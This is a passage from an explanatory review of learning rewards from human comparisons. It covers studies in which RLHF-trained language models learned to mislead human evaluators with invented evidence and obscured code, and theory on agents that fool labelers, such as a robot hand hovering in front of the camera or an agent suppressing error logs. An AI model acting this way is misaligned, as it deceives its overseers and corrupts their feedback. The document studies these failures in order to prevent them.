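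Afterwards, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. They could consult the passage and run the programs on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in approval of all outputs |
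|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, with a reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The middle columns give the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. The rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models hardly improved at the tasks.

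Evaluator carelessness doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward actual correctness, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This points to the flawed rewards as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

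The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read, and the evaluator could find the error.

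Wen and colleagues contrast this with cases in which a model exploits a flawed score without fooling anyone, such as a summarizer whose high-scoring text was barely readable. Developers can catch that kind of failure by looking at a few examples, but they may miss one that also convinces them. A detector based on a model's internal activity did little better than chance on the models in this study, although it was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

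The evaluators in this experiment had the passage or program in front of them but too little time to check everything, whereas a labeler comparing video clips from one camera view may lack the necessary information however long they look. The evaluators also judged single outputs as right or wrong rather than comparing pairs. Training used substitutes for human approval instead of their judgments. The misleading behavior learned from those substitutes still fooled the evaluators, which is harder than fooling the people whose answers had shaped the reward.

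### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In reruns of the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

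Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer language model and the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model full passages, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the other changes but went back to giving the policy short passages and the reward model none, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

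Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They write that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this and presents its methods as standard practice.

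The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading models, but it does not overturn the human judgments. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, which nobody else appears to have repeated either. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. However, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

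*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect support. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, while in a test about marketplaces, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. The study counted misleading language but did not measure how many people believed it, so it is not a replication.

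The flaw that Chandna and colleagues found is especially relevant to video clips, because a reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a labeler who can't see how far the hand is from the object. Both can judge only whether the result looks right. Withholding the passage was a choice that researchers could reverse, whereas a labeler with one camera view never sees the rest of the scene. The comparison is also imperfect because the language model often lacked the information to answer correctly, while a robot with accurate position data could in principle have learned to grasp. Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the policy and the reward model together, so their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, which limited how many they could do.

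## When the best-looking policy is not the best policy

Suppose labelers answer as many comparisons as the reward model needs, the model fits their answers exactly, and the agent finds the policy with the highest learned reward. That policy may still make the hand hover instead of grasping the object. In 2024, Lang and colleagues worked out when this happens and what mistakes labelers must be making when it does. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and can be followed using an example with two policies.

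In the example, a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. The robot can try to grasp, which succeeds with probability p = 0.6 and otherwise visibly misses, or it can hover in front of the camera, which looks like a grasp every time. These numbers are illustrative.

### Apparent return

The theory starts from a state sequence, a complete record of the world at each moment, including the distance between the hand and the object. The sequence's true return, G, is its total reward by the labeler's own standard. Different state sequences can produce the same video, so the labeler has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues represent this guess as a belief B, which gives each possible state sequence a probability given the video. The theory applies even if the belief is inaccurate or poorly reasoned.

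The apparent return of a state sequence s is the return a labeler expects after watching its video, O(s):

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over every state sequence s′ that the labeler considers possible. In the example, a labeler who sees the hand at the object believes with probability q = 0.8 that the grasp is real. The labeler therefore values the video at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, whether the hand is holding the object or hovering in front of it.

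Overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short.

| What happens | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Hovering | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Visible miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging each column over everything a policy does gives J, the policy's average true return, and J_obs, its average apparent return.

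| Policy | J | J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 6 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always hovering | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Honest attempts have a true value of 6 and hovering has a true value of 0, but hovering looks better to the labeler, by 8 to 4.8. This is because the labeler values the picture of a grasp equally in both cases, and hovering produces that picture every time, while honest attempts produce it 60% of the time.

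### Why unlimited comparisons teach the apparent return

The labeler's choices depend on apparent returns, so a learner can infer only apparent returns from them. Lang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, β, which measures how consistently the labeler picks the clip that seems better. With β = 0.25, the labeler prefers a clip that appears to show a grasp (worth 8) to one that shows a miss (worth 0) with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

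With enough answers, the learner can determine this percentage exactly and invert the formula. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, and dividing by 0.25 gives a gap of 8. The learner doesn't account for the labeler having seen only a video, so it scores both real grasps and hovering 8 higher than a miss. Repeating the calculation for every pair recovers G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one with the highest J_obs.

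This derivation requires that a given state always produce the same picture. If the picture varied at random, each preference percentage would be an average over several pictures, and inverting the formula on that average would give the wrong gap. The derivation also requires a learner that can assign any total reward to a behavior. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues adds up rewards for single steps, so it may be unable to match G_obs exactly.

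Lang and colleagues assume that people compute expected returns and choose by a formula. They acknowledge that real people don't, call the assumption optimistic, and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. That seems reasonable for the hand, since a less consistent labeler still couldn't tell the two behaviors apart.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy. Here the reference policy makes honest attempts and has the highest true return.

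- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation and its J are both lower than the reference policy's.

Hovering meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because overestimation rises from 0 to 8 and J_obs rises from 4.8 to 8. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because underestimation falls from 1.2 to 0 and J falls from 6 to 0.

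The hovering hand counts as overjustification, which is odd because the term is meant to describe an agent that sacrifices results to prove that it is doing well, and the hand doesn't prove anything. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who come to depend on outside rewards to keep working at a task. The hand's underestimation is zero only because it never grasps anything, so the labeler has no real grasps to doubt. It still meets the definition, which counts any fall in underestimation, whatever the cause.

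A better illustration is a robot that lifts the object and turns it in front of the camera. This makes the labeler certain that the grasp is real, but turning the object sometimes makes the robot drop it, so the success rate falls to 55%. If hovering were impossible, training would favor this display over plain grasping, because it looks better (J_obs is 5.5 against 4.8) even though it is worse (J is 5.5 against 6). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour advisor meeting on last week's work, which the student could explain in 15 minutes, and so has no time to plan what comes next.

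Deceptive inflation can even involve things the agent doesn't control, such as how an episode starts. In another example, some episodes start in a bad state. The best-looking policy gives up a later reward and moves straight to a state that leaves the labeler unsure how the episode began.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5 assumes unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, meaning that a state always produces the same picture. Under these assumptions, a policy with the highest apparent return but not the highest true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return.

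The proof rests on one identity. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Both sides equal −1.2 for honest attempts and 8 for hovering. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side must be larger for it. The right side must be larger by the same amount, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification. In the example, the increase is 9.2, of which the rise in overestimation contributes 8 and the fall in underestimation 1.2.

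The identity also limits how much worse the best-looking policy can be than the best one. If labelers were never wrong by more than half a point about any behavior, J and J_obs would differ by at most half a point for any policy, so the best-looking policy could be at most one point worse than the best. It can be much worse only if labelers make large mistakes about at least some of the behaviors that the policies produce.

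The theorem doesn't predict how often the best-looking policy is a bad one. It doesn't apply when the same policy is best by both measures, as when labelers see everything that matters.

### How reliable a depth cue has to be

Suppose a depth cue, such as OpenAI's white lines, exposes hovering in a fraction c of the starting positions, where it now looks like any other miss. In the remaining positions it still looks like a grasp. The two policies then have these apparent returns:

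- honest attempts: p × 10q
- always hovering: (1 − c) × 10q

Hovering still looks better than attempting a real grasp whenever 1 − c is greater than p. With p = 0.6, the cue has to expose hovering in more than 40% of starting positions before real attempts look better. A more skeptical labeler would not change this figure, because lowering q, the labeler's trust in the picture, reduces the value of hovering and of real grasps by the same proportion.

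Harder tasks need better cues. The cue has to work in more than 90% of positions if honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, and in more than 99% if they succeed 1% of the time. Early in training, nearly every task is hard for the agent, so even a good cue may not be enough while the agent is settling on a strategy. Raising the early success rate, for example by starting from human demonstrations, makes the same cue more effective.

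The calculation covers only policies that always hover or never do. A policy that receives the starting position as input can get a higher apparent return by hovering where the cue fails and trying to grasp everywhere else. If the cue works in half of the positions, this mixed policy has an apparent return of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 6.4, compared with 4.8 for always trying to grasp, but its true return is only 3. The mixed policy looks better than always trying to grasp for any cue that sometimes fails, although its true return rises as the cue improves, reaching 5.4 out of a possible 6 when the cue works in 90% of positions.

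### When suspicion helps

Skepticism doesn't affect how a labeler compares the hand's real grasp with a hover, because the two look identical. It matters when honest work leaves a different trace. In Lang and colleagues' main example, a software agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another point if the installation fails. The labeler sees only the log, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

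If the installation succeeds half the time, trying openly has a true return of 3.5, and trying with errors suppressed has a true return of 3. A labeler who thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure gives the suppressed version an apparent return of 4.5, so the agent learns to hide errors. If the labeler puts that chance above five in six, the open attempt looks better, and training produces the right policy.

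A labeler who is too suspicious can cause the opposite failure. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a labeler who is 90% sure that the log's silence about the installation hides a failure values that log at −4.4. The agent then gets a better evaluation by attempting the installation openly, even though the true return is −2.5. This is overjustification in the intended sense, because the agent openly makes an attempt that will probably fail so that it doesn't look as if it had hidden a failed one.

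### The argument and the objections to it

The case for expecting such failures outside toy examples has four premises:

1. The agent's reward follows the labeler's judgment.
2. The labeler's judgment follows the picture.
3. An easier behavior gives the same picture as success.
4. Training can find that behavior.

A reward model learns from labelers' judgments, and in practice it is fitted to only hundreds or thousands of answers. Its errors could favor real grasps, but they could just as easily favor hovering, because labelers treat the two alike. Removing the reward model doesn't help, since Lang and colleagues extend their result to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

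The example assumes that labelers judge only by the picture, but they might also use what they know about the robot. In the limiting case, a labeler knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. Such a labeler could give correct feedback without watching the clips. They would give no credit for an apparent grasp if the robot always hovers, and full credit if it always makes a real attempt, so J_obs would equal J for both policies, at 0 and 6. Lang and colleagues prove in general that such a labeler is not misled on average, but they call the assumptions unrealistic.

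The hovering policy can still look better to a labeler who knows roughly how the robot behaves. Suppose half of the clips come from each policy. Hovering then makes up 50% of all clips and real grasps 30%, so this labeler would give an apparent grasp a 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, probability of being real. The policy that actually tries to grasp would have an apparent return of 2.25, and the hovering policy 3.75.

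Labelers can't make honest attempts the single best policy by answering differently either, because their answers can depend only on the picture. Lang and colleagues show this with a three-action example of the same form. If labelers rank the picture of a grasp above a visible miss, hovering is the best-looking policy. If they rank it below, the robot learns to miss on purpose. If they rank the two equally, training doesn't favor any action.

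More information about the scene would help, but people could still mispredict what a behavior will lead to later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem.

**An easier behavior gives the same picture.** This premise depends most on the task. It is hard to imagine, for example, a robot that appears to do a backflip without doing one. Misjudgment alone doesn't produce a bad policy. If hovering were impossible, labelers would still value a real grasp at 8 instead of 10, but training would favor real attempts to grasp because they would look better than visible misses. Lang and colleagues construct cases where labelers overestimate the best-looking policy but it is still the best one, and others where they underestimate it and a better policy exists. To predict what training will produce, we therefore need to know how often labelers are wrong, which behaviors look like success in the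 clips, and how reliably the agent can produce them.

**Training can find the behavior.** The theorem is about the policy with the highest J_obs, which real training often doesn't reach. However, the same algebra works for any two policies. If training ends with a policy that looks better than honest attempts but is worse, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, even if some other policy would look better still. Hovering was probably easy to find, but a behavior that only looks like success is less likely to turn up if it requires a long series of precise movements, at least with a weak learner.

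### Whether modeling the labeler's belief repairs the reward

The standard method goes wrong because it treats a judgment about a clip as a judgment about what happened. A natural repair is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the labeler believes after seeing each clip. The algorithm would still choose rewards that make the labeler's answers probable, but it would first average the predicted returns over everything the labeler thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each possibility is.

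In the example, this belief-aware learner knows that the picture of a grasp means an 80% chance of a real grasp to the labeler. If a visible miss is worth 0, the answers lead to one equation:

0.8 × G(grasp) + 0.2 × G(hover) = 8

The true values, 10 and 0, satisfy the equation, but so do 8 and 8, and 0 and 40. With the last pair, the robot should always hover. More answers about the same pictures would only confirm the equation, so they can't show which solution is right.

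Theorem 5.2 covers the general case. Even with unlimited answers and exact knowledge of the labeler's belief, a learner can determine the true return only up to a constant and a set of possible changes that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In their notation, the set is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where the matrix **B** holds the labeler's beliefs and the matrix **Γ** turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences. A change to the returns belongs to the ambiguity if it meets two conditions:

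- It averages to zero under the labeler's belief for every possible video, so it would not change any answer.
- It can come from assigning rewards to individual states and adding them up.

Lowering the value of a grasp by 1 and raising the value of hovering by 4 meets both conditions in the example.

Requiring rewards to add up over states can sometimes remove the ambiguity. In a second software task, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log, which the labeler dislikes. A silent log could therefore mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried to install it. But the states the agent passes through when it stops after Python also occur in sequences with unambiguous logs, and comparisons of those logs determine the value of stopping. Any remaining value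 the labeler assigns to a silent log must come from the possibility that NumPy is installed.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Human comparisons can therefore determine only the average value of these two cases, so a reward function that strongly favors suppressing errors can fit the comparisons perfectly.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on four variations of these tasks. A program acted as the labeler and gave exact preference probabilities for 28 pairs of behaviors. They fitted one reward function with the standard method and another with the labeler's belief built in, then computed the best policy for each.

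| Task and chance of success | Labeler's belief about a silent log | Policy from the standard method | Policy from the belief-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Try with errors suppressed | Try with errors suppressed |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Try openly | Stop after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skip NumPy | Install it quietly (best) |
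| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Install it with the long log | Install it quietly (best) |

The standard method missed the best policy in all four cases, and the belief-aware method found it in three. In the row where the standard method skips NumPy, its policy meets both definitions of failure for the same reason hovering does.

The score of three out of four somewhat overstates how well the method works. The theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The other two successes are the NumPy cases, where theory guarantees the right answer if the fit is good enough. The tasks have only a handful of states, and the learner received the labeler's exact belief, which nobody has for a real person. The experiment shows that the mathematics works as intended, but gives little indication of how the method would perform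 with human labelers.

Belief-aware learning can also make things worse. Lang and colleagues describe a case in which the standard method picks the right action, but a belief-aware learner could choose a reward function that leads to a wrong one. When several reward functions fit the feedback, the learner therefore needs a cautious way to choose among them, which Lang and colleagues leave to future research.

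### Reducing the ambiguity

A different kind of picture can add the missing information. If the depth cue reveals hovering in some clips, and labelers rate those clips like any other miss, the learner gets a second equation, G(hover) = 0. Combined with the first equation, this gives G(grasp) = 10. In theory, the cue would only need to work in a few starting positions, as long as hovering has the same value in every starting position and the learner can recognize hovering from position data. The standard method would still reward hovering in every position where the cue fails.

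Theorem 5.4 shows that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the learner's assumption about the labeler's belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. For example, if the learner assumed q = 0.75 instead of 0.8, it would value a grasp at 8/0.75, or about 10.7, and still value hovering at 0, so the robot would make the same choice.

Describing the belief at all is a bigger obstacle, because nobody assigns probabilities to complete records of a robot's joints and surroundings. Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the object. In their theory, each behavior has features to certain degrees, and the labeler may believe it has them to different degrees. The return is the sum of the features, weighted by how much the labeler likes each one. For the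 robot hand, their opening example, they propose crediting positive feedback to the grasp the labeler believed had happened instead of to the hovering that took place.

Their Theorem 2.11 gives a condition under which the ambiguity disappears. The features of each behavior can be written as a list of numbers, and so can what the labeler believes about those features on seeing each clip. The condition is that scaling and adding the belief lists can reproduce the feature list of every possible behavior. For this to hold, any bad feature that can occur must be one the labeler sometimes believes is present.

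Lang and Forré illustrate this with computer code. If the reviewer never notices any security flaw, the reviewer's answers are equally consistent with a reward function that favors flaws and one that penalizes them. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses it elsewhere. Labelers who only occasionally notice a hovering hand could similarly resolve the ambiguity, provided the learner knows which clips fooled them.

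Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the labeler's features exactly. A substitute model "covers" the true one if it can represent every combination of true returns and labeler judgments that the true model allows. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a covering model with no ambiguity leads to the correct return. A more general model is more likely to cover the labeler's way of thinking, but it may leave more ambiguity. In a worked example with symmetrical situations, the ambiguity remains unless it is known that mirror images deserve equal rewards.

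For practical use, they propose taking the features from the internal activity of a large pretrained AI model. To represent the labeler's belief, one could give the same model only what the labeler saw, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

In the hand example, giving the model only the labeler's video would withhold the depth information that the video leaves out. But the method assumes that the model and the labeler get the same information from the video. If the model detected that a hovering hand looks slightly too large and the labeler didn't, the learner would wrongly treat the labeler's approval as approval of hovering.

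Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about scope in their work on language agents, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They object that hand-specified belief states don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

Grasping is a much narrower task, and researchers could measure the relevant belief by asking labelers how likely it is that the hand is holding the object. The average answer for clips that look like grasps would estimate q. Researchers would also need some clips in which labelers recognize hovering, because the first equation has more than one solution even if q is known exactly.

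## Clip length: what a second or two of video can show

A labeler's confidence that a hand is holding an object depends partly on how long they watch. A clip that stops as the fingers close doesn't show whether the object rises with the hand. A longer clip might, but it takes more time to watch, so labelers make fewer comparisons per hour.

### How researchers settled on short clips

Before 2017, Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

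The researchers found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length in this proportional range, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, for Atari.

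Suppose, for illustration, that comparing two clips takes either 3 seconds or twice the length of one clip, whichever is longer. A labeler could then compare 1,200 pairs of 1.5-second clips in an hour. Half-second clips would also allow 1,200 comparisons, but each would provide less information. The number would fall to 600 with 3-second clips and 300 with 6-second clips.

Christiano and colleagues also trained the simulated robots on comparisons of single frames. The results were much worse than with clips, and they concluded they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. They couldn't test this on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames at once. Very short clips also produce more ties. In games where points are rare, neither clip in a pair may contain any, and a program that chooses between clips by score then has to call them equal.

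Choosing a length this way makes good use of the labeler's time, but the clip may still be too short to reveal a failure. A labeler may need only a second to understand a picture of a hand around a ball, and still be wrong about whether the hand is holding it.

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), human labelers watched two clips of about 2 seconds each, one after the other. Mu, Luan and colleagues showed human labelers 1.5-second clips in *S-EPOA* (2024).

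Labeling time keeps growing with length for much longer videos. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked errors in generated robot videos. A minute-long video took them five to six times as long as a ten-second one. Each pass took about 24 times the video's running time, because they watched the video repeatedly and marked the start and end of each error to a tenth of a second. Choosing the better of two clips is much less work, so the growth with length is more relevant here than the factor of 24.

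### What happens after the clip ends

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Most people would prefer the second clip, even though the scrape is the only damage in either clip.

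Whether a labeler prefers the doomed car depends on what they count. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it, ignoring what came before and what follows. Regret measures how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. When nothing is left to chance, Knox and colleagues define it as

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given state. Suppose that a scrape costs 1 point, a crash costs 10, and nothing else matters. The doomed car could still have braked at the start of its clip, while the other car could do no better than a scrape.

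| | Doomed car | Escaping car |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total at the start, V\*(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total at the end, V\*(end) | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

A labeler who judges by partial return prefers the doomed car by one point, which gives a 73% chance of choosing it under the Bradley–Terry formula. A labeler who judges by regret chooses the escaping car more than 99.99% of the time. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one available, regardless of how the action turned out, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

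The standard reward model assumes that people judge by partial return. The car can still learn to avoid crashing if other clips show crashes, because labelers will mark those clips down. The reward model can then learn that a crash loses 10 points, and an agent that maximizes total reward will brake in time. But if the labeled clips never show the crash, nothing counts against driving at the wall.

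### Whether people judge by partial return

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a small amount. The participants then compared clips of three moves each. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

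Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Regret also predicted their answers better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. In a more flexible formula fitted to the same answers, the value of the clip's final state had 94% as much weight as the rewards within the clip, and the value of its first state had 53%.

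People therefore seem to judge a clip almost as much by where it leaves the agent as by what happens in it. This keeps them from preferring the doomed car, but it also gives an agent another way to fool them. Someone who sees fingers close around a ball will probably credit the lift they expect next. A labeler who credited only the lifts they had seen would not be fooled by a hovering hand, but couldn't guide the robot until it happened to lift something.

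The participants could easily judge the van's prospects because they knew the rules and could see the map. But a single camera view of a robot hand can hide the fact that matters most for predicting what happens next. Training people to judge by regret, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) investigates, would not help them see it.

Knox and colleagues also found a problem with comparing only clips of equal length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals equally, so it doesn't affect which clip is preferred. But it can change what the agent does if the task ends when the agent succeeds. An agent that loses a point per step will hurry to the goal, while one that gains a point per step will avoid it for as long as possible.

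They saw this happen in the delivery game. Some of their pairs included clips in which the game ended early, which effectively shortened those clips. Without these pairs, the policy trained under the partial-return assumption scored −12.7 on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. The policy trained under the regret assumption scored 0.999. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks.

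### Tests of clip length with simulated labelers

Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery game. A program compared the clips by partial return or by regret, and a learning algorithm that assumed the same rule fitted a reward function to those comparisons. They did this with seven amounts of data, from 3 to 3,000 comparisons, and counted how often the resulting policy was close to the best possible. The table shows the correlation between clip length and success, averaged over the seven amounts of data.

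| How the program judged | Its answers | Average correlation between length and success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Always consistent | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Partly random | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | Always consistent | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Partly random | 0.47 | 0.016 |

With seven amounts of data, 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can give, and it means the correlation was positive for all seven. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the benefit. Knox and colleagues judged from their graphs that the benefit was large in the first row, smaller in the second and minor in the last.

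Longer clips helped most when the program didn't account for what came after the clip, presumably because a longer clip includes more of the consequences. A program whose judgments were based on regret already accounted for them. Its advantage was clear for short clips but had mostly disappeared at 20 steps.

These tests held the number of comparisons fixed, although a person would need much longer to compare 20-step clips than single steps. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, held the total amount of footage fixed instead. Their method trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that labelers correctly add up the rewards within a clip and then estimate how well the agent will do afterwards, with an error of at most ν. The error in the estimated value of the policy is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

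[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

L is the number of steps in a clip and N is the total number of steps the labeler watches. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The square-root term is the sampling error. It grows with clip length because the same amount of footage yields fewer long clips. The ν term comes from misjudging what happens after the clip, and it shrinks with clip length because the misjudged future is further away and counts for less. More footage reduces only the sampling error, so with single-step clips the full error ν remains no matter how many clips the labeler watches.

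Suppose that γ is 0.99, labelers can be wrong about the future by up to 10 points, they watch a million steps, and δ is 0.05. The limit on the error is 10.2 for single steps, 7.5 for 50-step clips and 3.8 for 300-step clips, but rises again to 6.1 for 1,000-step clips. The best length is about 290 steps. With only 100,000 steps of footage, the best length falls to about 140, because there are fewer long clips to compare. A 50-step clip, a common choice in this field, still leaves 61% of the error about the future.

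Assmus and colleagues checked the trade-off on a simulated running robot, using clips of 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of footage. In results averaged over 4,000 runs, the best clip length increased with the amount of footage, as the formula predicts. This supports the trade-off, but the simulated labeler was given the robot's rewards both during and after each clip. The experiment therefore didn't test a labeler who could be misled by how a clip looks.

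### Clips that are hard to compare

Short clips also make small differences harder to see. If one robot runs at 5 meters per second and another at 5.5, they are 0.75 meters apart after 1.5 seconds and 3 meters apart after 6 seconds. Mu and colleagues acted as labelers and judged 60 pairs of clips for each of several differences in true return. The smaller the difference, the less often their answers matched the true ranking.

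They also showed that choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, as the 2017 system did, makes this worse. Suppose each model's estimate of the gap between two clips can be off by 1 point in either direction. If the true gap is 0, the predicted probabilities range from 27% to 73%. If the gap is 5, they range only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The models therefore disagree most about clips that are nearly equal in value, which people also find hardest to judge.

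Mu and colleagues instead favor pairs in which the robot is using different skills with different predicted returns. On a running task with a simulated walking robot, a program that imitated human uncertainty could tell 46% of these pairs apart, compared with 24% of pairs chosen by disagreement. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, the improvement was only two to three percentage points.

This approach would not help much with a hovering hand. A hover and a real grasp differ greatly in true return, but a reward model fitted to answers from labelers fooled by the hover predicts similar returns for both. The method would therefore be unlikely to pair them, and if it did, both clips would still look like grasps to the labelers.

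Another difficulty is that short clips often show different parts of a task. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to take hold of the handle and then pull it. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) cut 20-step clips from successful attempts at this task and found that people clearly preferred clips from later in the attempt. This preference gives the robot little help, because the arm has to reach the handle before it can pull it.

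If a task has ten equally common stages, about one in ten randomly chosen pairs of clips shows the same stage twice. If people always prefer the clip from the later stage, the other nine in ten reveal only the order of the stages. Luan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of wasted comparisons grows with the square of the number of stages. Their method estimates how long the current policy takes to get from the situations in one clip to those in the other, and favors pairs for which that time is short.

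They tested it on a simulated door-opening task in which a program labeled the comparisons. After 2,000 comparisons, the robot succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, compared with 29% for PEBBLE, an older method that chooses pairs by disagreement. After 10,000 comparisons, the rates were nearly 100% and 93%.

Labelers who prefer clips from later stages of the task will also tend to prefer behavior that only looks like a later stage. A hovering hand seems to have reached the grasping stage, so they should prefer it to a hand that is still on its way. Pairing clips from the same stage would remove the hovering hand's advantage in some comparisons, but it would not help labelers distinguish a hover from a grasp. Clips long enough to cover the whole task would avoid the mismatch in stages, and might also show whether the grasp worked.

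### Whether longer clips would expose a false grasp

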